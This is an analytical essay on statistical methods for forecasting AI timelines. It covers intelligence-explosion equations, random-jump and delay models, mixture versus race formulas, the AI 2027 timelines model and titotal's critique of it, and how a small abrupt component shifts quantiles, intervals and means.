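If ε is zero, A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If ε is negative, the doublings get slower. If it is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, by a factor of 2^(−ε). Chan and colleagues average published estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With ε = 0.39, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume 4.5 months for the first, so all the doublings together take

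4.5 × (1 + 0.763 + 0.763² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19.0 months

The infinite series has a finite sum, so A passes every finite level within 19 months. The exact solution of the equation also becomes infinite in finite time. A^(−ε) falls at a constant rate from A₀^(−ε) and reaches zero at T* = 1 / (ε · c · A₀^ε), when A becomes infinite.

Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also expect ε to fall below zero eventually, as AI approaches physical limits. Their calculation stops after nine doublings, or about 17 months, when progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

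Extending the calculation much further gives absurd results. Ten years of progress at the starting pace amounts to about 27 doublings. Under the equation, the 27th doubling finishes just before the 19 months are over and takes only three hours, whereas a frontier training run can currently take three months or more.

The equation measures time from the point when AI does all the research, so it can only help date later milestones, such as superintelligence. A forecaster can add the explosion time to the date of full automation, but the result again depends on the central forecast.

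### When improvements arrive at random

The smooth equation gives a single date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a distribution of dates by modeling progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies A by a fixed factor. The wait for the next one follows an exponential distribution with a rate proportional to A^ε, so the waits tend to shorten as A grows. The explosion time is the sum of all the waits.

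Using the values from Chan and colleagues, the smooth equation blows up after 16.65 months. This is earlier than the 19 months above because growth in the smooth version speeds up during each doubling as well as between doublings. The size of the improvements then determines how widely the dates spread:

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Mean time to explosion | 5–95% range | Chance within 12 months |
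|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | practically zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

Fast and slow waits average out over hundreds of small improvements, but when each improvement is a doubling, a few early waits account for most of the variance, with the first alone contributing about 42%. Larger improvements also raise the chance of a very early explosion, even though they make the mean date later. The size of an improvement is therefore an important input, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it has no direct empirical counterpart.

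The uncertainty shrinks as the explosion approaches, but only in proportion to the time left. If each improvement is a doubling and the parameters are known, the mean remaining time is 4.2 times the expected wait for the next doubling, and the 5–95% range is 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. For instance, when the expected wait is one month, the explosion is probably still two to seven months away.

Uncertainty about ε has a larger effect on late dates. In the smooth equation, T* = 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate of A. The wait exceeds t only if ε is between 0 and 1/(gt). If the forecaster's probability density for ε is roughly constant near zero, the chance that ε falls in that narrow range is proportional to the range's width. The chance of a wait longer than t therefore falls as 1/t, so doubling t halves it. An exponential tail falls much faster because it loses the same fraction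 of what remains each year.

A 1/t tail has an infinite mean. Values of ε between 0.001 and 0.01 are a tenth as likely as values between 0.01 and 0.1, but their waits are ten times as long, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Each lower tenfold range adds that amount again, without end.

The median wait can still be short. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r, the ratio λ/β, based on the 90% credible interval of 0.727 to 2.094 for one field of AI research. It gives a 74% chance that r exceeds 1 (equivalently, that ε > 0). Given an explosion, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of the waits exceed five years and 7.4% exceed ten. The infinite mean is a reason to report quantiles instead. In the cases with very long waits, growth hardly accelerates for years, so they fit better in the central component than in the abrupt one.

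Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not empirical forecasts of AI development. The model leaves out limits on computing power and data, keeps ε constant, and begins at full automation. It can help a forecaster choose the shape of a distribution, but it provides no evidence that an explosion will happen or when full automation will arrive.

### Delays in the feedback loop

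The finite-time explosion also requires each improvement to help with research immediately. In another version of the model, Li and colleagues assume that new software takes a fixed D months to deploy, so today's research labour depends on software quality D months ago. That quality was finite, so it can produce only finite progress over the next D months. The same holds for every later period, so A never becomes infinite in finite time, however large r is. The result doesn't cover a system with a second feedback channel that works without delay.

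Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting trips around the feedback loop. He calls the duration of one trip the generation time. If the first trip takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many trips fit into four years. But if the trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total grows without limit and there is no explosion date. There is also no explosion date if the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that more research effort cannot make growth arbitrarily fast unless improvements also reach a successor system sooner.

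Growth with a delay can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. In a rough numerical solution with these settings, ten years of progress takes about four years, compared with under 17 months in the smooth equation without delay. Whether that counts as abrupt depends on the forecaster's threshold, but a delay of a few months can move the dates by years.

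### Transitions that only change the growth rate

Ord considers it plausible that the generation time falls until it reaches a floor. Growth would speed up until then, continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off. In this scenario, the transition would change the growth rate, and the milestone would follow after a lag.

Suppose smooth progress would reach the milestone in m years, and a transition after S years makes progress k times as fast. The remaining m − S years of progress then take (m − S)/k years, so the milestone arrives at

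T = S + (m − S)/k

With m = 10 and k = 10, if the transition comes after one year, the milestone arrives at 1.9 years. Even if the transition is immediate, the milestone takes a year to arrive. If S follows the running example's exponential distribution, this lag lowers the abrupt component's chance of reaching the milestone from 18.1% to zero within one year, from 33% to 20% within two years, and from 63% to 59% within five years. With k = 2, the milestone is at least five years away, and the change is better treated as a faster trend in the central component.

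The lag needs its own distribution. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Model's forecasts for one stretch of takeoff have medians between 9 and 18 months, but 90% quantiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years. Adding a fixed lag of one year would miss most of that spread.

Economic milestones can come even later. In Maresca's model, productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year as soon as transformative AI arrives, an assumption taken from Davidson. Productivity then doubles in 2.6 years instead of 39, but a tenfold increase still takes almost nine years. If transformative AI arrived next year, productivity would reach that tenfold milestone almost a decade from now.

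## Joining the two parts into one forecast

A forecaster can combine a distribution for smooth progress with one for an abrupt transition in two main ways. In a mixture, the world is one of two types, and the forecast averages the two distributions, weighted by the probability of each type. In a race model, both routes run at once, and the forecast uses the earlier arrival date.

The mixture suits an abrupt transition that depends on an existing but unknown fact, such as whether some undiscovered training method would let today's computers do AI research unaided. If no such method exists, more years of searching won't help. The race suits a chance that recurs every year, such as a lucky discovery at one of many laboratories while the rest keep scaling up existing methods.

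### The race formula

Let M be the date when smooth progress would reach the milestone if nothing overtook it, and S the date when a jump would. The milestone arrives at whichever is earlier. It is still missing at time t only if neither route has reached it, so if the two dates are independent,

1 − F(t) = (1 − F_central(t)) · (1 − F_abrupt(t))

If the hazard of an abrupt jump is 1% a year, the probability of no jump by year t, 1 − F_abrupt(t), is e^(−0.01t). At five years this is 0.951. Multiplying it by 0.834, the probability that gradual progress has not led to arrival by then, gives 0.793, so the combined forecast puts the chance of arrival within five years at 20.7%.

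| Forecast | Within one year | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central component alone | 0.06% | 4.0 years | 10.0 years | 25.0 years |
| Mixture, weight 5% | 0.97% | 3.6 years | 9.7 years | 24.5 years |
| Race, jump hazard 1% a year | 1.06% | 3.5 years | 9.2 years | 22.7 years |
| Race, jump hazard 0.4% a year | 0.46% | 3.8 years | 9.7 years | 24.0 years |

The mixture and the 1% race give nearly the same probability for the first year, but their medians differ by half a year. In an independent race, the hazard rates of the two routes add up, so the jump contributes 1% a year until the milestone is reached, whereas in the mixture its contribution starts at 1% a year and declines.

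The jump arrives first in about 12% of futures in the race model, more than twice the weight of an abrupt arrival in the mixture. Lowering the hazard to 0.4% a year reduces that share to 5% and makes the medians match, but the first-year probability of a jump is then only half the mixture's. A forecaster who switches from one model to the other therefore has to choose between preserving the chance of a jump next year and preserving the chance that a jump ever brings the milestone.

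F_central also has a slightly different meaning in the mixture and the race. In the mixture it describes the futures in which no jump brings the milestone, while in the race it describes when smooth progress would reach the milestone if no jump interrupted it. Jumps are more likely to interrupt slow futures, because those leave more time for one to happen. The median date is therefore 9.4 years instead of 10 among the futures of the 1% race in which smooth progress reaches the milestone first.

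Independence is a doubtful assumption, since more money for AI research would probably bring both dates forward. If the dates tend to be early or late together, the formula gives too high a probability. Whether or not the dates are independent, F(t) lies between the larger of the two routes' probabilities and their sum. At ten years that range is 50% to 59.5%, and independence gives 54.8%. At one year the range is 1.00% to 1.06%, so the assumption hardly affects the near-term forecast.

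A forecaster may also doubt whether the abrupt route exists and expect a race if it does. If p is the probability that the route exists, the formula becomes

F(t) = (1 − p) · F_central(t) + p · [1 − (1 − F_central(t)) · (1 − F_abrupt(t))]

In the running example, there is a 5% probability that a jump could bring the milestone, and such a jump would take five years on average. The quantiles are then 3.6, 9.6 and 24.5 years, almost the same as the plain mixture's. But smooth progress reaches the milestone first in about a fifth of the cases where a jump could bring it, so the probability that a jump brings it is 4.1%.

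### Simulating the forecast

The formulas are enough for simple distributions. For anything more complicated, a simulation takes a few lines of code:

1. Draw a standard normal number Z and set the smooth date to M = 10 · e^(0.715Z) years.
2. For a mixture, draw a number between 0 and 1. If it is below p, replace M with a date from the abrupt distribution, which in the example is −5 · ln V, where V is another random number between 0 and 1.
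3. For a race, skip step 2, draw a jump date S = −100 · ln V, and keep the earlier of M and S.
4. Repeat 100,000 times and sort the dates. The 10,000th is the 10% quantile and the 50,000th is approximately the median.

For instance, Z = 0.5 gives a smooth date of 14.3 years. If V = 0.9, the jump comes at 10.5 years, and we record that date because it is earlier.

Estimating a small probability precisely takes many runs, more than estimating a median does. In 5,000 runs of the example mixture, about 49 futures reach the milestone in the first year, with a standard deviation of 7, or 14% of the estimate. With 100,000 runs, the standard deviation falls to 3% of the estimate.

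Steps 2 and 3 assume that a jump completes the path at once. A smaller jump raises the capability level partway and leaves the rest to smooth progress. Suppose a jump at time S is worth J years of progress. If smooth progress has not arrived by then, the milestone comes at

T = max(S, M − J)

On a ten-year path, a jump after three years that is worth four brings the milestone at year six. A jump worth eight would bring it immediately, at year three. If J is fixed and only the first jump counts, there is again a formula:

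F(t) = F_central(t) + (1 − e^(−0.01t)) · [F_central(t + J) − F_central(t)]

The second term covers futures in which a jump has already happened and smooth progress was no more than J years from the milestone. With J = 5, the first-year probability is 0.30% and the quantiles are 3.8, 9.6 and 24.1 years. A forecaster who expects five-year jumps but uses the plain race formula would overstate the first-year probability more than threefold. If the size of a jump is uncertain, the simulation can also draw J. It can allow further jumps by moving forward a month at a time.

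### A published mixture of curve types

The timelines model behind the scenario *AI 2027* is a mixture, although its components are types of growth curve and none of them is a sudden jump. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, predicted when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extrapolates the time horizon. Each simulated future draws one of three curve types:

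- On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time.
- On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
- On the subexponential curve, each takes 10% more.

In the original April 2025 version, Eli Lifland gave the superexponential curve a weight of 45%, the exponential 45% and the subexponential 10%. Nikola Jurkovic gave them 40%, 50% and 10%. A mixture is reasonable here because only one curve can describe the trend, and the forecasters didn't know which.

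The best public model could then do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and the central estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, which is 16.3 doublings away. Jurkovic's threshold was 1.5 months of work, about ten doublings away. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curves reach the two thresholds as follows:

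| Curve | Time to Lifland's threshold | Time to Jurkovic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Exponential | 6.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Subexponential | 14.0 years | 5.9 years |

The choice of curve matters much more for the distant threshold. These times leave out other parts of the model, including the assumption that AI speeds up research along the way. With everything included, Lifland's median for this method was August 2027, and the 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039.

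The superexponential curve has an unusual property. If the first doubling takes τ months, n doublings take

τ · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10τ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the total approaches 10τ, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten initial doubling times. With τ = 4.5 months, that is 45 months, or around the end of 2028. The starting level doesn't affect this limit, because a lower start only adds doublings to a series whose sum can't exceed 10τ.

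For example, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds adds almost 36 doublings. This delays Lifland's threshold by 13 years on the exponential curve but by only eight months on the superexponential curve.

### titotal's critique and the modellers' reply

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, objected to this insensitivity to the starting level. titotal also argued that the model put too much weight on a curve with little support in data or theory, and that it fixed the 10% reduction without allowing for any uncertainty. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the modellers accepted several corrections but said that, on reflection, they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% probability.

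On the starting level, they answered that the doubling time should depend on capability, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This rule removes the inconsistency but gives strange results far from the data. If the horizon started at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. The modellers doubt that such a short horizon means anything. It is better to treat the curve as a rough approximation around the levels that METR has measured.

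The modellers had three kinds of evidence for superexponential growth, one of which was the fall in METR's doubling time since 2024. titotal pointed out that a lasting change to a faster exponential, or a temporary burst, would look the same over so short a period. The modellers agreed that this evidence was weak.

Another argument, since withdrawn, was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after finishing them. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion, because it makes progress look faster than it was when the trend is based on release dates. Suppose a company finishes one model in January 2023 and releases it seven months later, then finishes another in January 2025 and releases it after one month. The company finished the models 24 months apart but released them only 18 months apart.

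The remaining arguments are theoretical. One is that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite horizon. titotal found this unconvincing, since even a thousand-year horizon means a task that would take an immortal programmer a thousand years. On the model's central curve, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, too little time for computing power, data or staff to change much.

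The modellers reply that METR measures horizons by how long people take, so an infinite horizon only requires an AI to match people on every task they can do, given appropriate time and computing power. An infinite horizon would be implausible if it measured intrinsic difficulty, because some tasks would always remain too hard. The modellers add that doubling a horizon of 1,000 years depends mainly on planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another, while doubling a horizon of one minute depends more on specialist knowledge.

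These arguments make it plausible that the curve eventually bends upward, but they don't show that it had begun to bend at 15 minutes or that each doubling should take 10% less time. Lifland later checked the formula against his intuition. He estimated how hard successive doublings would be, and only then looked at what his answers implied. His estimates suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

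titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. It implied that AI had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been with no AI at all. The cause was a coding error in how the model filled in the speed of research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 at the end. The modellers had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, halfway along. The code interpolated the whole multiplier and produced √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Correcting this made the median about nine months later.

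Even in a corrected model, the data can't determine the weights. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 measurements. Both curves fitted about equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other predicted a horizon of a few months by then. The modellers agreed that many curves fit, and defended their use of judgement by arguing that planners need some estimate and that an explicit model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair reason to publish the model, provided that readers treat the 45% as an opinion.

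Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. Better treatment of diminishing returns to research moved the median 13 months later. He also made the 10% reduction uncertain and let superexponential growth begin partway along the path. Only 25% of the simulated futures were superexponential from the start, and the chance of switching to superexponential growth rose as the horizon grew. This version is closer to a transition partway along a path than to a mixture of fixed curve types.

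Fixing the problems that both critics had found, and a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Model, which replaced this model in December 2025, kept the curve, with a central estimate that each doubling of the horizon is 8% shorter than the last. If effective compute grew steadily, the horizon would therefore become infinite after 12.5 times the initial doubling time.

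### Counting the same idea twice

A mixture can count the abrupt transition twice, even if each component is reasonable, because the central distribution may already include it. Expert surveys are the clearest case, since they rarely exclude breakthroughs. Suppose the respondents' combined forecast is the running example's mixture, with 5% already on an abrupt transition. A forecaster who uses it as the central component and gives a second abrupt component 5% of the weight raises the total abrupt weight to 9.75% and the first-year probability from 0.97% to 1.8%.

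The best solution is to ask people for dates on the assumption that no abrupt transition occurs. If only the overall forecast is available, a forecaster can try to remove the abrupt part:

F_central(t) = (F_survey(t) − p · F_abrupt(t)) / (1 − p)

The subtraction also tests whether the survey forecast could include the proposed abrupt component. In the running example, that component contributes 0.9 percentage points in the first year. If a survey gives only 0.5% for that year, subtracting the component leaves a negative probability, so the respondents can't have included it in their forecast. The forecaster then has to choose between the respondents' near-term estimate and his or her own, or combine the two as rival opinions.

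Double counting can also be harder to spot. Lifland and Jurkovic include both superexponential growth in the horizon and a speed-up from AI's help with research. The speed-up already covers the possibility that AI progress could suddenly begin to accelerate itself, so adding a jump for that reason would count it twice.

Overlapping terms have a large combined effect. Reaching Lifland's threshold takes 73 months on the exponential curve and 37 on the superexponential one. If AI also raised the pace of research to four times its present level, at a steady percentage rate as the work proceeds, the exponential path would shorten to 40 months and the superexponential path to 20, before any allowance for a jump.

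titotal suspected that the two effects overlapped. Another critic objected to the evidence, arguing that if AI assistance had already sped up research, this could explain METR's faster recent trend, which then couldn't also support an inherently superexponential curve. Lifland replied that the effects are separate. He is right that both could operate at once, since one concerns how much research each doubling needs and the other how quickly the research gets done. But a trend in calendar time can't separate them, so the objection about the evidence stands.

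A forecaster can check for overlap by naming an observation that would change one term but not the others. If successive doublings needed less and less effective compute, that would favour the superexponential curve. Measurements of how much AI speeds up companies' research are evidence about the automation term. One new system far above both trends would be evidence for jumps. If the forecaster can't name a separate observation for the abrupt term, it probably repeats something in the central component and should be dropped. Such an observation is easier to name for a breakthrough from a neglected approach than for a sudden intelligence explosion.

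### Slowdowns and milestones that never arrive

Someone who adds only early surprises will end up with an earlier forecast, whether or not early surprises are more likely than late ones. The objection is correct as far as the median is concerned, and the remedy is to give unexpected delays a component too. With weights p for an abrupt transition, s for a slowdown and n for "never", the forecast becomes

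F(t) = (1 − p − s − n) · F_central(t) + p · F_abrupt(t) + s · F_slow(t)

The "never" component has no term of its own because it contributes nothing at any date.

Lifland and Jurkovic's models assume no pandemic, nuclear war or other large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no major disruption to supply chains. Any of these could delay the milestone, so a slowdown component might have to cover them.

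Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to a slowdown that makes every date in the central component three times as far away, with a median of 30 years. The forecaster also gives 5% to "never" and 5% to the abrupt component, which leaves 80% for the central one.

| Forecast | Within one year | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central component alone | 0.06% | 4.0 years | 10.0 years | 25.0 years |
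| With an abrupt component | 0.97% | 3.6 years | 9.7 years | 24.5 years |
| With abrupt, slowdown and "never" components | 0.96% | 3.9 years | 11.1 years | 42 years |

Adding late surprises makes the median later than it was before the forecaster added anything, but hardly changes the first-year probability. Late surprises take probability from the central component, which had almost none in the first year, so they can cancel the abrupt component's effect on the median without cancelling its effect on the first year.

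It takes only a small "never" component to restore the original median. If m is the central median and there is no slowdown component, the required weight is

n = p · (2 · F_abrupt(m) − 1)

In the example, F_abrupt(10) is 0.865, so n is 3.6%. A forecaster has no reason to choose that number just to make the weights cancel, because each weight should reflect how likely its event is.

There is also some reason to treat a slowdown differently from an abrupt transition. The lognormal already gives a 6% chance that the milestone is more than 30 years away, about a hundred times the probability it gives the first year, so an ordinary slowdown may need no extra term. Lifland and Jurkovic's more detailed method, for instance, already halves the growth rate of computing power from 2029, and their subexponential curve allows for doublings that become steadily harder. Adding a slowdown component for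 the same reasons would count them twice. A permanent failure to reach the milestone would need its own term, because a lognormal's cumulative probability approaches 100% over time.

In a race model, the forecaster also has to decide which routes a slowdown affects. A chip shortage might delay scaling but leave a breakthrough from a new idea possible, whereas a ban on AI research could stop both. If smooth progress can stop but jumps remain possible, a constant 1% annual chance of a jump will still eventually produce the milestone, after another century on average. A simulation meant to include futures in which the milestone never arrives must therefore stop both routes in those futures.

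## What the extra term does to medians, intervals and averages

Forecasters usually publish a median and an 80% interval. In the running example, the 5% abrupt component barely changes these figures, although it makes arrival within one year about fifteen times as likely. Quantiles are stable here because they depend on how much probability lies before a date, not on how early that probability falls.

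### How far a quantile moves

Let q be the central quantile at level α, so that F_central(q) = α. For the median, α is 0.5 and q is 10 years. Adding the abrupt component moves the quantile to a new date q_p, by which the mixture has accumulated the same share:

(1 − p) · F_central(q_p) + p · F_abrupt(q_p) = α

Differentiating both sides with respect to p and then setting p to zero gives

f_central(q) · dq_p/dp + F_abrupt(q) − α = 0

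For a small weight, the shift is therefore about

q_p − q ≈ −p · (F_abrupt(q) − α) / f_central(q)

The mixture's extra probability by date q is p · (F_abrupt(q) − α). Dividing this by the central density gives the size of the shift in years. At the median, F_abrupt(10) is 0.865 and the density is 0.0558 per year, so the shift is −0.05 × 0.365 / 0.0558, or −0.33 years. Solving the mixture equation exactly also gives −0.33 years.

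| Quantile | F_abrupt there | Central density per year | Shift from the formula | Exact shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (4 years) | 0.551 | 0.0614 | −0.37 years | −0.37 years |
| 50% (10 years) | 0.865 | 0.0558 | −0.33 years | −0.33 years |
| 90% (25 years) | 0.993 | 0.0098 | −0.47 years | −0.48 years |

The upper end moves furthest in years, even though the extra probability there is small, because the central density at 25 years is so low that a small change in probability corresponds to a long stretch of time. In percentage terms, the lower end moves most, by 9%, compared with 3% for the median and 2% for the upper end.

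In robust statistics, the influence function of a quantity is the rate at which it changes when a tiny share of the probability moves to a single point. *Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression* (2023) derives the influence function of a quantile by the same differentiation. It equals −(1 − α)/f(q) at every point before q and α/f(q) at every point after it. *RIF Regression via Sensitivity Curves* (Alejo, Montes-Rojas and Sosa-Escudero, 2021) shows that, for mixtures in general, the first-order shift is the average of the influence function over the added distribution, which for a quantile is the formula above.

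The influence function has the same value at every date before q, so a small chance of a jump next month moves the ten-year median as far as the same chance of a jump in year nine. An abrupt component that adds less near-term probability can also move the median more. For example, a transition that needs three breakthroughs in a row, with the same five-year mean as the exponential, adds far less to the first-year probability. But it moves the median slightly further, to 9.61 years instead of 9.67, because more of its probability falls within ten years.

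### How far the lower end can fall

The shift formula requires dates for the abrupt component, but a forecaster who has only its weight, p, can still bound the change. Whatever the dates, F(t) cannot exceed (1 − p) · F_central(t) + p, so it can reach α only if F_central(t) is at least (α − p)/(1 − p). If p is below α, the mixture's α quantile therefore cannot be earlier than the central distribution's (α − p)/(1 − p) quantile. *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation* (2015) proves this limit for a normal central distribution mixed with an arbitrary one, along with a matching upper limit at the central distribution's α/(1 − p) quantile. The result carries over directly to the running example's lognormal, and the argument works for any other central distribution.

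With α at 10% and p at 5%, the level is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, and the central component reaches it at 3.1 years. The lower end of the interval therefore cannot fall below 3.1 years, even if all of the abrupt component's probability falls on tomorrow. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI reaches the milestone tomorrow could publish a median of 9.5 years and an 80% interval of 3.1 to 24.5 years, and readers could not tell from those figures that the forecast includes that chance.

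The protection weakens as p approaches α. The limit is 3.8 years for a weight of 1% and 1.9 years for a weight of 9%. At 10% the protection disappears, because the abrupt component alone can then supply the first tenth of the probability at any date. *When large n is not enough* (2015), which studies ratios of quantiles such as those used to compare high and low incomes, gives the general rule that the smallest contamination that can push a quantile to one of its extremes is the smaller of α and 1 − α. Contamination of 10% is therefore enough to do this to either end of an 80% interval, while the median requires 50%.

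A forecast reaches the limit only if its dates for the jump are very early. With the example's exponentially distributed dates, a weight of 20% lowers the 10% quantile only to 2.5 years. If the mean wait for the jump is one year instead of five, the same weight lowers it to about eight months, while the median is still eight years.

The shift formula does not reflect this threshold. With a 10% weight on immediate arrival, it puts the lower end at 2.5 years, but the true 10% quantile is zero. *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation* repeats David Donoho and Peter Huber's comparison of the influence function to a material's stiffness, or how much it gives under a small load, and of the threshold to its breaking strength. A forecaster whose weight is close to 10% should solve the mixture equation exactly instead of relying on the slope.

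### Results for different weights

The table keeps the example's exponential dates and changes only the weight.

| Weight p | Within one year | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Standard deviation | 90% quantile ÷ 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 4.0 years | 10.0 years | 25.0 years | 10.5 years | 6.3 |
| 1% | 0.24% | 3.9 years | 9.9 years | 24.9 years | 10.5 years | 6.3 |
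| 5% | 0.97% | 3.6 years | 9.7 years | 24.5 years | 10.5 years | 6.8 |
| 10% | 1.9% | 3.3 years | 9.3 years | 24.0 years | 10.4 years | 7.4 |
| 20% | 3.7% | 2.5 years | 8.6 years | 23.0 years | 10.2 years | 9.2 |

Giving the extra term a 1% weight almost quadruples the first-year probability but moves no quantile in the table by more than a tenth of a year. A 20% weight raises the first-year probability to over fifty times its original value and moves the median earlier by less than a year and a half.

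The standard deviation falls as the weight rises, from 10.55 years without an abrupt component to 10.48 at 5% and 10.20 at 20%. The reason is visible in the formula for the variance of a mixture, where μ stands for a mean and σ for a standard deviation:

σ² = (1 − p) · σ_central² + p · σ_abrupt² + p(1 − p) · (μ_central − μ_abrupt)²

The central component has a mean of 12.9 years and a variance of 111, much of which comes from a long tail of late dates. The abrupt component has a variance of only 25, and its mean is 7.9 years earlier. With a 5% weight on the abrupt component, the three terms of the mixture's variance are 105.7, 1.3 and 3.0, which add up to 109.9, slightly less than the central component's 111. The variance falls because the mixture moves some probability from dates 40 or 60 years away to dates that are, in years, not very far from the mean. Measured by the standard deviation,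 the forecaster therefore becomes slightly more certain after allowing for an abrupt transition.

A logarithmic scale gives the opposite result, because on it the step from one year to two is as large as the step from 20 to 40. The standard deviation of ln T rises from 0.71 to 0.80 at a weight of 5%. The interval narrows slightly in years, from 21.0 to 20.9, but the ratio of its upper end to its lower end grows from 6.3 to 6.8. The logarithmic scale suits timelines better, because for most plans the difference between one year and two matters far more than the difference between 30 and 31.

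### Forecasts of a level instead of a date

An abrupt component also has little effect on the average date. With a 5% weight, it moves the mean from 12.9 years to 12.5. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the influence function of a mean as x − μ, the distance between the added point and the current mean, which has no upper limit. But a forecast date can't be earlier than today, so an early transition is at most 12.9 years below the mean, and a 5% weight on it can lower the mean by at most about eight months.

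Forecasts of a level, such as the size of the economy in 20 years, have no such limit on the side where the surprises are. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% to output growing at 2% a year and 5% to output growing at 30%. After 20 years, output is 1.02²⁰, or 1.49 times today's level, in the first case and 1.3²⁰, or 190 times, in the second. The median is 1.49. The mean is

0.95 × 1.49 + 0.05 × 190 = 1.4 + 9.5 = 10.9

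The 5% scenario supplies 87% of the mean, and its share grows with the forecast's horizon:

| Years ahead | Median output (today = 1) | Mean output | Share of the mean from the 5% scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 37% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 87% |
| 30 | 1.8 | 133 | 99% |

The 80% interval does not reflect the small chance of fast growth. Both its ends are 1.49 after 20 years, because the forecaster assumes no uncertainty within either scenario. If the weight on fast growth rises above 10%, the upper end jumps to 190.

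Averaging the growth rates before compounding them also understates mean output. The average growth rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4% a year. Compounding that for 20 years gives 1.95 times today's output, less than a fifth of the mean found by compounding each scenario separately and then averaging. A forecaster who puts a probability-weighted growth rate into a long-range budget model therefore removes most of the effect of the unlikely scenario.

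The mean is only as reliable as the assumptions about the tail. Doubling the weight to 10% nearly doubles the mean, from 10.9 to 20.3. Lowering the fast growth rate from 30% to 20% instead cuts it to 3.3. Nobody has data on how long an economy could grow at either rate, so any report of the 10.9 figure should state the assumptions behind it. The right summary also depends on its use. If each doubling of output is equally valuable, the mean of the logarithm is the relevant average, and the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 1.9-fold increase.

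The example also assumes that fast growth starts immediately. If growth instead switches from 2% to 30% when the transition comes, and transition dates are exponentially distributed as in the running example, mean output after 20 years falls to 5.7, and the abrupt scenario still accounts for three quarters of it.

That dominance depends on the assumption that smooth progress never brings fast growth. In the running example, smooth progress will probably reach the milestone within 20 years. If reaching it by either route raised growth to 30%, mean output would be about 28 times today's level without an abrupt component and about 31 times with one, so the extra term would add about a tenth to the average. A small weight dominates an average only when it falls on outcomes that the central component practically excludes, so the forecaster has to estimate each route's effect on the economy as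 well as its timing.

### Published distributions and the case for hedging

Real forecasts are often much wider than the running example, which makes a small extra term even harder to see. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that causes civilisation-scale changes, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years after he wrote. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5.

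A lognormal with Ord's median and lower end matches the early part of this forecast well. It gives 21% within five years and 1.1% within one year, and the one-year figure is about the same as the running example's with its abrupt component included. The lognormal's upper end would be 48 years, so Ord's late tail is much longer. Adding the example's 5% component to this curve would raise the first-year probability only to 1.9%, whereas adding it to the example's narrower central component raised that probability fifteenfold. Adding it would also be a mistake if Ord's judgement already allows for sudden jumps. He told Robert Wiblin in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

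His case for wide distributions is that well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast gives almost no chance that the others see things more clearly. He adds that the forecasters' own distributions are already wide. Every estimate in a 2023 summary by Epoch AI had an 80% interval at least 50 years long. In March 2026, even Kokotajlo's interval for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a median of 2030. His distribution gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones.

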